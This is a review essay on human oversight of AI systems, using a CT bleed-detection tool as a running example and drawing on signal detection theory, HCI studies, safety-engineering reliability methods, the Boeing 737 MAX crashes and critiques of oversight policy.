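In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on unclear evidence. The "signal" is an error by the AI system. A radiologist, for example, rarely gets proof that the tool is wrong, so she has to decide whether hints, such as a slightly bright patch in an unflagged scan, are enough evidence of an error.

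An overseer's performance depends on her sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and on what Langer, Baum and Schlicker call response bias, her readiness to report an error given a certain amount of evidence. A nervous radiologist and a relaxed one could be equally sensitive but override the AI at very different rates. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, a plain accuracy score mixes sensitivity with response bias, and signal detection theory provides measures that separate them.

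Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overrides 10% of the correct ones.

| | She overrides | She accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong outputs | 30 errors corrected | 20 errors remain |
| 950 right outputs | 95 new errors | 855 stay right |

Without the reviewer there would have been 50 errors. With her there are 115, made up of 20 wrong outputs she accepted and 95 correct outputs she wrongly overrode. She judged both kinds of output correctly more often than not, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so she introduced more errors than she removed.

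The general rule is short. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those that she catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides. The share of errors after oversight is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is lower than *p* only if

*f* < *hp* / (1 − *p*).

In the example, *f* has to stay below 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 3.2%, which means she must spoil fewer than 30 of the 950 correct outputs. If the vendor improves the tool so that only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the limit drops to about 0.6%. An overseer who improved the old version's results could therefore worsen the new version's, even if she performs just as well as before.

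Overriding less often would reduce the number of errors, but signal detection theory suggests that the overseer would still do little better than having no overseer. In the theory's simplest version, the evidence of error forms two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones, and sensitivity (written *d*′) is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. Catching 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overriding 10% of right ones corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.5. To leave the fewest errors at that sensitivity, she would intervene only when the tool was more likely to be wrong than right. Because wrong outputs are so rare, she would need strong evidence to intervene. She would correct about 6 of the 50 wrong outputs and spoil about 3 of the right ones, leaving 47 errors, compared with 115 at her current threshold and 50 with no overseer. To keep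 catching 60% without adding errors overall, she would need a *d*′ above 2.1, which would require better evidence, better training or both.

The calculation assumes that an override always turns a wrong output into a right one, and that all errors are equally bad. The second assumption is false for head scans. If the 30 corrections were all missed bleeds and the 95 new errors were all needless alarms, the hospital should keep the overseer as long as a missed bleed is more than about three times as bad as a needless alarm, which it surely is. The hospital could also give her a milder option than overriding, such as asking a colleague for a second look. A mistaken request takes a few minutes but doesn't add an error to the report.

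Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the analysis to unfair outputs, but find that somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before an overseer can detect departures from it. Suppose one recruiter thinks a fair shortlist has equal numbers of men and women, while another thinks it treats equally qualified applicants alike. They would mark different rankings as errors, and nobody could calculate either recruiter's hit rate until their employer chose a standard. The AI Act requires oversight to protect fundamental rights but leaves much of this choice to others.

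### Twelve graders try to oversee an AI

Much of this is theory, but for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who knew the underlying task well to do the overseeing and describe what it was like. The 12 participants, six from computer science and six from psychology, took part in four workshops in groups of three. All had graded students' work, but they had hardly any experience of using AI to do it.

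Each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first, participants received 82 student answers, a sample solution and the points that an AI model had awarded. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system. Participants then discussed how they had approached the task and what they had needed. In the second session, each group built a paper mock-up of the interface they would have liked.

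Most participants started by grading the answers themselves. All four groups described comparing their own marks with the AI's, and all four later concluded that this couldn't work. One psychologist had understood the assignment but said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored, useless or unsupported, although some hoped such a system might save time.

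On reflection, participants thought it better to check only some of the answers, but they differed on which. Many suggested extreme cases, such as answers with no points or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. Some wanted to protect students whom a harsh mark would fail. Others favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One participant concentrated on full marks because it seemed efficient, then felt bad about taking points away from students. Another tried to save students from failing unjustly and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. An overseer who looks for unjust fails will leave most of the over-generous marks in place. What an overseer finds rewarding seems to influence which errors she looks for, and the signal detection account, with its single threshold, doesn't fully capture this.

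Faas and colleagues identified four needs in the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI's abilities and reasoning, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others. Their mock-ups reflected these needs. Every group added ways to sort or group the answers. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons encouraged them to regrade everything, and one of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Another group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with fellow tutors. Two groups wanted the AI to keep them company, as a chatbot with a human name or a penguin that danced when a student did well. Faas and colleagues warn that a likeable AI might make its overseers more biased or too reliant on it.

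The researchers combined these findings with SMART, an existing model of good work, and arrived at twelve considerations for designers. These include giving overseers varied work, showing them the effect of their interventions and keeping their responsibilities separate from the AI's. The considerations are prompts for reflection and can conflict. For example, showing an overseer how many tests she hasn't checked gives her feedback, but it may lead her to go back to grading all of them.

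Twelve people aged 20 to 32, working for 20 minutes, can't show what overseers in general need. The workshops were also about experiences and wishes, and nobody has yet shown that the resulting interfaces would help people catch more errors. The most convincing finding is that every group slipped into grading. The same may well happen elsewhere when an expert oversees a system that does her former job.

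Not every remedy would work in the hospital. The reading radiologist needs an "accept" button because she has to sign every report. The senior radiologist who audits her department is in a position more like the graders'. An audit screen that grouped unflagged scans by risk, and offered no way to rewrite individual reports, might keep the auditor's attention on how the tool and the department are performing.

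### Explanations, forced reflection and better jobs

HCI researchers have studied explanations more than any other remedy. Explanations are meant to improve epistemic access by showing why a system produced its output. If the CT tool highlights the region that led it to flag a scan, the radiologist may see immediately that it has mistaken a harmless calcification for blood. This works because checking the highlighted region is quicker than searching the whole scan. But when the tool misses a bleed, it has nothing to highlight, so this kind of explanation helps least with the more dangerous error.

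An explanation can also make an output more persuasive without making it easier to check. In signal detection terms, the overseer becomes less willing to override the system but no better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Gaube and colleagues conclude from the research that explanations and transparency have limited effects and do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention.

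Another approach is to direct the overseer's attention to the cases that need it. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* proposes a monitor that alerts people to potentially unfair outputs. With experience, they may learn to predict where the system will go wrong. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system decides by itself if the set has only one answer; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this has produced more accurate decisions. If the CT tool gave both "bleed" and "no bleed" as possible answers, the radiologist would have to decide. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not protect her when the tool gives a single answer that is wrong.

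Forced reflection addresses anchoring, the tendency to notice whatever agrees with an answer one has already seen. A designer can make users think about a case for a while before they make a final decision, or hide the system's output until they have reached their own view. Sterz and colleagues report that enforced thinking time seems to counter anchoring to some extent, but that people like such systems less.

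This can be awkward to do with the CT tool. The hospital could hide the flag until the radiologist has recorded a first impression, but if the tool has also reordered the worklist, the radiologist can tell from a scan's place in the queue whether the tool flagged it. The hospital would have to choose between using the tool to find urgent cases sooner and keeping the radiologist's judgement independent of it. It could compromise by hiding the flags only on scans of patients who can safely wait.

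Work design covers the parts of the job that a better interface cannot fix. Sterz and colleagues draw on research on work motivation, which recommends varied and significant tasks, some autonomy, and feedback on results. A radiologist who never learns whether her overrides were correct has little chance of improving her sensitivity, so the hospital could tell her what later scans or surgery revealed. It could also train her on examples of the tool's mistakes, which Sterz and colleagues expect would help her recognise similar ones at work.

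Accountability is harder to get right. Having to explain decisions can encourage care, but if the hospital requires a written report only when a radiologist disagrees with the tool, she may accept a doubtful output because she can't yet put her reasons into words. Requiring a short explanation for a random sample of decisions, including those where she agreed, would remove that incentive but take some of her time.

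### Users and assigned overseers

HCI's case is strongest where the law is least specific. The same person, with the same training and formal authority, may oversee a system well or badly depending on what appears on her screen and how her employer organizes her workday. The graders in the workshops knew their subject and knew that their job was oversight, but the layout of a page was still enough to make one of them start grading again. If this is typical, effective oversight requires more of a deployer than carefully choosing a competent person.

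The field's main limitation is that much of its evidence concerns users making single decisions. In a typical experiment on AI advice, a participant sees a case and a recommendation, decides, and moves on. Faas and colleagues note that interface research has mostly dealt with such decisions, and they call for longer studies of people who carry out oversight regularly. An assigned overseer may have to watch thousands of outputs, nearly all of them correct, over many months without making any of the underlying decisions herself.

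How much this matters depends on who the overseer is. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, points out that when a system advises professionals, the person assigned to oversee it will typically be its user. The radiologist who reads the scans has both roles, so research on single decisions is directly relevant to her, even if an experiment can't reproduce the conditions of a night shift.

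It is much less informative about the clinical safety officer. She looks for changes that may be visible only across hundreds of scans, and she intervenes through committees and vendors. She also shares the work with others, which creates problems that an experiment on one person can't reveal. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffused responsibility. The senior radiologist and the safety officer could likewise easily assume that the other would notice if the tool got worse.

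## The view from safety engineering: a safeguard whose reliability must be shown

The clinical safety officer's job of watching equipment that nearly always works is fairly new in hospitals, but chemical plants, power stations and airlines have employed people to do it for decades. When safety engineers count on such an operator to prevent an accident, they want to know how often the operator will fail.

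The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, publishes guidance on control systems at sites with major accident hazards. Under this guidance, an operator who must act for a safety function to work is part of the safety-related system, along with the sensors, valves and power supply. The company must then account for the operator's failures as it would for a valve's.

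A hospital that took the same approach would have to commit to a specific claim, for example that when the CT tool misses a bleed, the reading radiologist finds it from the images within an hour of the scan at least nine times out of ten. Stating that a radiologist reviews the tool's output would not be enough. The specific claim contains a task, a time limit and a failure probability. It also depends on feedback, since the radiologist can act only on what reaches her. It could also be false, for instance if unflagged scans wait three hours at night.

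### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank described supervisory control of undersea robots, in which a person directs a computer that handles each movement. Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Someone who oversees an AI system usually performs fewer of these functions. The radiologist monitors the CT tool and can intervene in its results, but the vendor decided what the tool looks for and the hospital decided how it orders the worklist. As a result, she lacks the knowledge a supervisor gains by planning the work.

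Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of automation, and engineers still use versions of it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then notifies the person, and at level 10 it acts without consulting or notifying the person.

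Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop. Levels 6 and 7 would both count as a human on the loop, although the person can prevent an action at level 6 and can only try to undo it at level 7. This difference matters a great deal for an insulin pump, because nobody can undo a dose, but hardly at all for a reordered worklist.

A single level of automation is rarely enough to describe a whole system. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and lets each stage have its own level. In this model, the CT tool is highly automated in its analysis, only suggests a diagnosis, and may act on the worklist by itself.

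The scale doesn't indicate which level is safe. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a way to choose a level for critical infrastructure such as power grids, based on factors that include the time available and the consequences of a mistake. It would leave the millisecond balancing of a grid to the machine, within limits people set beforehand, because a person is too slow to help. It would require a person's approval before a system restores service after a failure, when a wrong step could cause major harm. For an engineer, then, keeping people out of a particular decision can be the safe choice, provided that something else protects against harm.

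### The ironies of automation

A supervisor has to be able to take over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this gets harder as the automation gets better. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a beginner again. He also takes over at the worst possible moment. Something has probably gone wrong with the plant, and he needs more skill than usual to deal with it. (Whether people who work with AI lose their skills in the same way is a question for the evidence on error detection.)

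The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in immediately after an alarm has had no such preparation and acts on very little information.

Citing Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is rather strong, since Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals as time went on but still caught most of them. But she was right to conclude that a plant where someone must notice a rare event quickly also needs an automatic alarm. Someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes try to keep operators attentive by making them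 fill in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is making them well. If the computer weighs more factors and does so faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That may require the same judgement that the company thought inadequate.

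How far this applies to AI depends on whether the overseer can reach the answer another way. The radiologist can, because she can read the scan herself. A loan officer who has only a credit score is much closer to the position Bainbridge described.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also suggested that the computer make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault without alerting the operator can hide it until it is beyond control. Similarly, if a CT tool kept producing confident scores after a scanner fault, the safety officer would have no reason to investigate.

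None of this helps with failures that unfold within seconds. Bainbridge thought those failures require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### A controller with a model of the process

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, gives a more general account of what an operator needs. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, where the controller can be a person or a machine. Any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works and what state it is in. A person who supervises automation also needs a model of the automation.

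Feedback keeps those models accurate, and accidents can follow when the models no longer match reality. The safety officer sees the number of alerts fall but doesn't know about the new scanner, so her model of the process is out of date. The hospital has lost control of the tool, even though no component has broken and she has been diligent, has a dashboard and has the authority to ask for a suspension.

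Leveson's method for finding such hazards starts from the controller's actions. An action can be unsafe if the controller fails to take it when the process needs it, takes it when it causes harm, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The hospital can examine the decision to suspend the tool in these four ways. The safety officer might not ask for a suspension when misses increase. She might get one on a night when the department depends on the tool to find urgent cases. The suspension might come weeks late, or the hospital might lift it before the vendor has fixed the fault. For each case, an engineer would ask what information or belief could lead a sensible person to act that way, and then change the system to prevent it.

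Leveson disagrees with part of her own profession about assigning probabilities to human error. Many industries do it, but she is sceptical because what an operator does depends heavily on the conditions that designers and managers create.

### One failure in ten

The best-known figure, from HSE's guidance, is that an engineer typically assumes an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, with regular monitoring and review of those arrangements, may reduce this to one time in a hundred, but no lower.

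HSE wrote the page containing these figures when parts of IEC 61508, the main international standard on the functional safety of electronic systems, were still drafts, but it has kept the same dividing line. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in December 2020, HSE sorts the alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes. The less demanding class applies if a company claims that an alarm and the operator's response together cut a risk by up to a factor of ten. A company that claims more has to treat the arrangement as a full safety system that includes the operator. HSE sets no reliability figure for the operator in this newer document, and it warns that the methods for estimating one require expertise.

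The older guidance indicates what a company must do to claim more than a factor of ten. The alarm should be independent of the equipment that runs the process, so that one fault can't disable both. It should look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while active. The operator needs a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and training in carrying it out. The company should also state and verify the workload it has assumed.

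Few people who review AI outputs work under such conditions, and their task is usually harder. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem and, if well designed, indicates what to do about it. When the CT tool misses a bleed, the radiologist gets no warning. One in ten is therefore convenient for an example, but a hospital would have no grounds for using it to estimate the share of the tool's missed bleeds that its radiologists also miss.

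*The ironies of human factors* (2025) also objects that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge had similarly noted that companies rely on operators to fill the gaps because written procedures can't cover every event. She called it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. A failure probability counts the times operators didn't do what the engineer expected but leaves out the times they did something better.

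### What a second reviewer adds

If an AI system produces 10 dangerous outputs a year and a reviewer misses 1 in 10 of them, one gets through each year. If the organisation adds a second reviewer who is just as good, and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, she will miss 1 in 10 of those the first let through, so only one will get past both reviewers every ten years.

In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out a method that became known as the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). They called it "most unusual" for one person's work and another's check of it to be fully independent. The two people may have had the same training, see the same misleading screen, or trust each other.

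THERP deals with this by having an analyst choose one of five levels of dependence between the two people. Let *p* be the probability that the second reviewer would miss an error if she worked independently. At moderate dependence, the probability that she misses an error the first reviewer has already missed rises to

(1 + 6*p*) / 7.

This moves the probability one seventh of the way from *p* to certainty. For *p* = 0.1 it gives 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23, which matches the handbook's table. The probability moves one twentieth of the way at low dependence and half of the way at high dependence.

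| Dependence between the reviewers | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous outputs left per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.10 |
| Low | 15% | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 23% | 0.23 |
| High | 55% | 0.55 |
| Complete | 100% | 1.00 |

With moderate dependence, the second reviewer is still well worth having, but more than twice as many dangerous outputs get through as the simple multiplication gives. The gap widens as the reviewers get better. If each would miss only 1 in 100 alone, about 0.015 dangerous outputs a year would get through under moderate dependence, fifteen times the 0.001 expected under independence. However good the second reviewer is, under the formula she misses at least one in seven of the errors that got past the first.

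Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with someone checking his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures and immediately re-adds it in the same direction, dependence is high, because he will probably repeat any mistake. If he re-adds it from bottom to top, dependence is low, though he may still misread a 3 that looks like an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts over, they would treat the arithmetic as independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will very likely misunderstand it again the next day.

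The same reasoning suggests that a hospital would get more from a second radiologist if she read the scan before seeing her colleague's report, and preferably without seeing the tool's flag. Waiting a day would help little if both radiologists have the same mistaken belief about what the tool can detect. The AI Act's two-person rule for face matches requires separate verification, but two officers from one unit who look at the same pair of photographs might still make highly dependent judgments.

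The 0.23 is best understood as an informed guess, surely closer to the truth than 0.1, but its second decimal place means little. Swain and Guttmann chose the spacing of the levels because it produced believable answers for nuclear plants, after rejecting two other scales whose results they found unrealistic. They also advised analysts to use real data instead of the model where such data existed. Yang and Park have since set out to revise the equations from experiments, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a newer model of how a first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts.

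### Drivers who have to cope

Road vehicles are a harder case because carmakers don't choose or train the people they rely on. ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, handles this through controllability, the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. These people may include pedestrians and other drivers.

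For each possible malfunction, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would matter, and how controllable it is. Controllability has four classes. C0 covers malfunctions that are controllable in general. In C1, at least 99% of people could usually avoid the harm, in C2 at least 90% could, and in C3 fewer than 90% could. The three ratings determine how rigorously the carmaker has to develop the component, on a scale from A to D, with D the most demanding.

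If a fault could occur in ordinary driving and kill someone, the component needs level D when the fault falls in C3, level C in C2, and only level B in C1. Optimistic assumptions about how well drivers will cope can therefore save a carmaker a good deal of work, so they need evidence. Under the standard's guidance, if all 20 drivers in a test cope with a malfunction, the result supports a controllability of about 85% at a confidence level of 95%. By the same arithmetic, showing 99% would take about 300 drivers in a row without a failure.

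"Controllability" has another meaning in AI standards. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification in which the term refers to whether people can observe an AI system and take control from it in time. A system could do well on that measure and still produce faults that most drivers couldn't handle.

Standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, describes the driver's role at different levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5 and separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten. At level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel becomes a "fallback-ready user". She doesn't have to watch the road, but she must be qualified to drive, able to take over, and receptive to a request from the car or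 to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. At level 4 the car can bring itself to a safe state without her.

J3016 distinguishes being receptive from monitoring. A person in an office is receptive to the fire alarm without listening for it all day. Requiring only receptiveness means that nobody has to watch for rare events for hours, which Bainbridge thought hopeless. But it leaves the other difficulty she raised, because someone who has been reading email doesn't know what the surrounding traffic is doing. J3016 assumes that a level 3 system will usually keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover, but it is a classification and doesn't establish that this is long enough.

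UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to check that the driver is available, for example from her eye and head movements. She is the preferred fallback, but if she ignores a request to take over, the car has to slow down and stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

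In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, pilots would notice the movement at once, pull back on the control column, and use the trim switches to relieve the force. If that wasn't enough, they would follow an existing procedure and cut the power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. Based on that assumption, Boeing rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

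The US National Transportation Safety Board examined this reasoning in a September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the bad sensor data also made the control column vibrate and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out which problem to deal with first, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

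According to the US House transport committee's 2020 final report, Boeing knew from simulator work years earlier that taking more than ten seconds to respond could be catastrophic. The Lion Air pilots also had no mental model of the system they were trying to counteract, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual with the regulator's agreement.

A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before, with the same fault and a third pilot in the cockpit. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew, who knew about MCAS from the bulletins issued after the first accident, also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

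US and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, including speed control. They may well be right, but this does little to justify Boeing's assessment. If an aircraft's safety depends on the pilots' response, the assessment has to allow for the mistakes that ordinary crews make when several warnings go off together.

As part of the remedy, pilots now have to practise the failure in a simulator, but most of the redesign reduced the demands on them. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they disagree, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and can't push harder than a pilot can counter with the control column alone.

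### Why engineers want a number

The 737 MAX illustrates the value of writing safety assumptions down, even though Boeing followed a formal process and still relied on a false assumption. Because Boeing had recorded it, investigators could find it, compare it with what the crews did, and identify the test that Boeing should have run. A promise that "pilots will remain vigilant" would have given them much less to check. The AI Act requires "necessary" competence, and the best-known definition of effective oversight in HCI relies on "sufficient" power and knowledge. Neither requires a hospital to make a claim that the next year's missed bleeds could show to be false.

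A reliability figure also limits how much an organisation can ask of a person. Suppose a hospital can tolerate no more than one uncaught dangerous output every two years, or 0.5 a year, from a tool that produces 10 a year. It needs a twentyfold reduction, but a radiologist who misses 1 in 10 provides only a tenfold one, leaving one a year. A second reader would cut that to 0.23 if dependence between the two were moderate, but only to 0.55, still above the limit, if it were high. If the hospital can't keep its readers reasonably independent, it will have to buy a better tool or use this one for fewer tasks.

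Most importantly, the method can lead to the conclusion that no person could do the job. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but this does not mean that it always is. An engineer who finds that a failure leaves the operator two seconds to react will not count the operator as a safeguard, and will ask for an automatic one or a different design. This protects patients and passengers, and it also protects the operator from being blamed for failing at an impossible task.

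### Decisions with no agreed failure rate

Showing that a safeguard is reliable requires an event that people can recognise as a failure. A later scan can confirm a missed bleed, and nobody disputes that an aircraft has crashed. Many of the decisions that concern lawyers produce no such event. For example, a reviewer of recruitment shortlists has no miss rate until her employer chooses a standard of fairness.

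Degrading treatment is harder still, because the outcome can be correct. A system might rightly assess an asylum seeker's claim as weak, and a reviewer might confirm the refusal without opening her statement. The case would not be counted as a wrong decision, but she could still reasonably say that the state had treated her as a file. ISO 26262 does not cover that complaint, since it defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. This definition makes sense for brakes, but under the AI Act, oversight is also meant to protect fundamental rights.

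An engineer could reply that an agency can record parts of the procedure, such as how often reviewers open the statement, how long they spend on it, and whether they have the power to change the result. The agency could use these records to identify reviewers who never open a statement and have plainly failed. But it could not tell from them whether a reviewer who read every page and took the full twenty minutes ever considered that the applicant might be telling the truth.

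Under the concept of tolerable risk, engineers accept that some failures will happen and try to make them rare enough, so 0.23 dangerous outputs a year may be acceptable for a machine. But an official can't easily tell a family that its wrongful eviction fell within the permitted number. An average failure rate also doesn't show who bears the errors. Two benefits offices could each wrongly refuse 1 applicant in 100, with the errors falling more or less at random in one office and almost entirely on people with foreign names in the other.

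## The critics' view: a role that reassures the public and takes the blame

The best-known criticism of human oversight concerns public offices such as these. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, on human oversight of the software that governments use to make or inform decisions. He found that the policies depend on people being able to oversee the software, and that hardly anyone had checked whether they can. He argues that they mostly can't, and that policies relying on them do harm by making bad software easier to adopt and leaving a junior official to answer for it.

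Green uses "oversight" more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues. He means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. The radiologist reading a head scan would count as an overseer, but the senior radiologist and the safety officer would not, so his criticism applies to them only indirectly.

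### From a doubtful assumption to a false sense of security

Judges, social workers and benefits officers have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to each person's circumstances, and these aims conflict. Algorithms are supposed to make decisions consistent, but Green notes that the ones governments use have often been inaccurate or biased, and they can't adapt to a case nobody foresaw. Letting a person make the final decision looks like a way to gain consistency while keeping human discretion.

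The policies try to do this in three ways, and Green finds a similar gap in each. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a person who changes nothing. Others stress that officials can override the algorithm, which helps only if they override it in the right cases. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" involvement, as Washington State does when its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions. These depend on officials understanding the software and resisting automation bias, and Green reads the research as showing that people can't reliably do that either.

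He then argues that even if the person provides no real protection, the promise of protection helps the system politically, because it answers objections that might otherwise have stopped it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that the score would not determine the sentence, because the judge could weigh it against other information and disagree. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, the score stays in use without the safeguard that helped to persuade the court.

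Responsibility for a mistake then shifts down to the official who made the decision. The vendor can say that its product only gives advice, and the agency can say that a trained official decided. The official has to explain the mistake despite having chosen neither the software nor the caseload.

Research supports the first step, although people who can't reliably catch errors may still catch some, as the officials who rejected most of the automated matches on air passengers did. The political step is less well supported because it depends on what governments would have done without an oversight rule, which a survey of policy documents can't show. They might have examined the software more closely or dropped it, as Green hopes, but they might also have used it with nobody checking.

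Jake Goldenfein criticises the research itself. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), the abstract of a paper for a 2026 conference in Singapore, he objects that empirical studies try to draw general findings from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". He also thinks that much of the wider literature ignores context and treats oversight as a single thing. He distinguishes between overseers whom the law treats as final decision-makers, as system operators and as inputs in a supply chain. A judge with a risk score and a driver in a self-driving car have different employers, powers and exposure to blame, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

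This is only a partial defence of oversight. Goldenfein accepts that studies consistently find no improvement in performance, and he suggests that managers also use oversight to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. If he is right, better evidence alone won't persuade organisations to give up oversight.

### Making the institution justify itself first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system before using it. He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone or to ban them altogether.

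A benefits agency that wanted software to flag likely fraud would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for this decision. If the software violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, however good the overseers are. The agency would also need evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions. If there were none, it could run experiments in which people use the software. It would then publish the justification and could start using the software only after democratic review and approval.

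This puts the burden of proof on the body that wants to use the system. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires less of public bodies. They must describe their oversight measures when they assess how certain high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but they do not have to win public approval or show that the measures work.

The proposal fits a benefits agency better than a private hospital, which has no electorate to consult about a CT tool. It also depends on being able to recognise a good result. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, supports much of Green's approach but warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what counts as a good result, as they do about fairness.

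### Oversight built on distrust

Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and asks how to design institutions with that in mind. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its elections, courts and divided powers are designed to guard against incompetent or corrupt officials.

Laux turns this into six principles for oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability through complaints and courts, and transparency. A hospital that followed them might test whether its radiologists catch the CT tool's errors and publish the results, change its outside auditor every few years, and give patients a way to challenge a decision. Rotation matters because an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client. But it also removes auditors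 just as they are learning how the system fails, and Laux says institutions will have to balance these effects.

Laux's work on group decisions helps in assessing the AI Act's two-person rule on face matches. A second person makes it harder for one corrupt or careless official to act alone. If the aim is better judgement, however, Laux argues that two people are almost always too few, because their individual errors have little chance of cancelling out, and he would add a third.

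Laux considers his principles more certain to improve overseers' incentives than their competence, and he thinks rotation could even reduce competence. This limits his reply to Green, whose main objection is that people can't do the task. An honest, well-supervised official may still be unable to tell which risk scores are wrong, but justification might at least reveal this before anyone relies on her.

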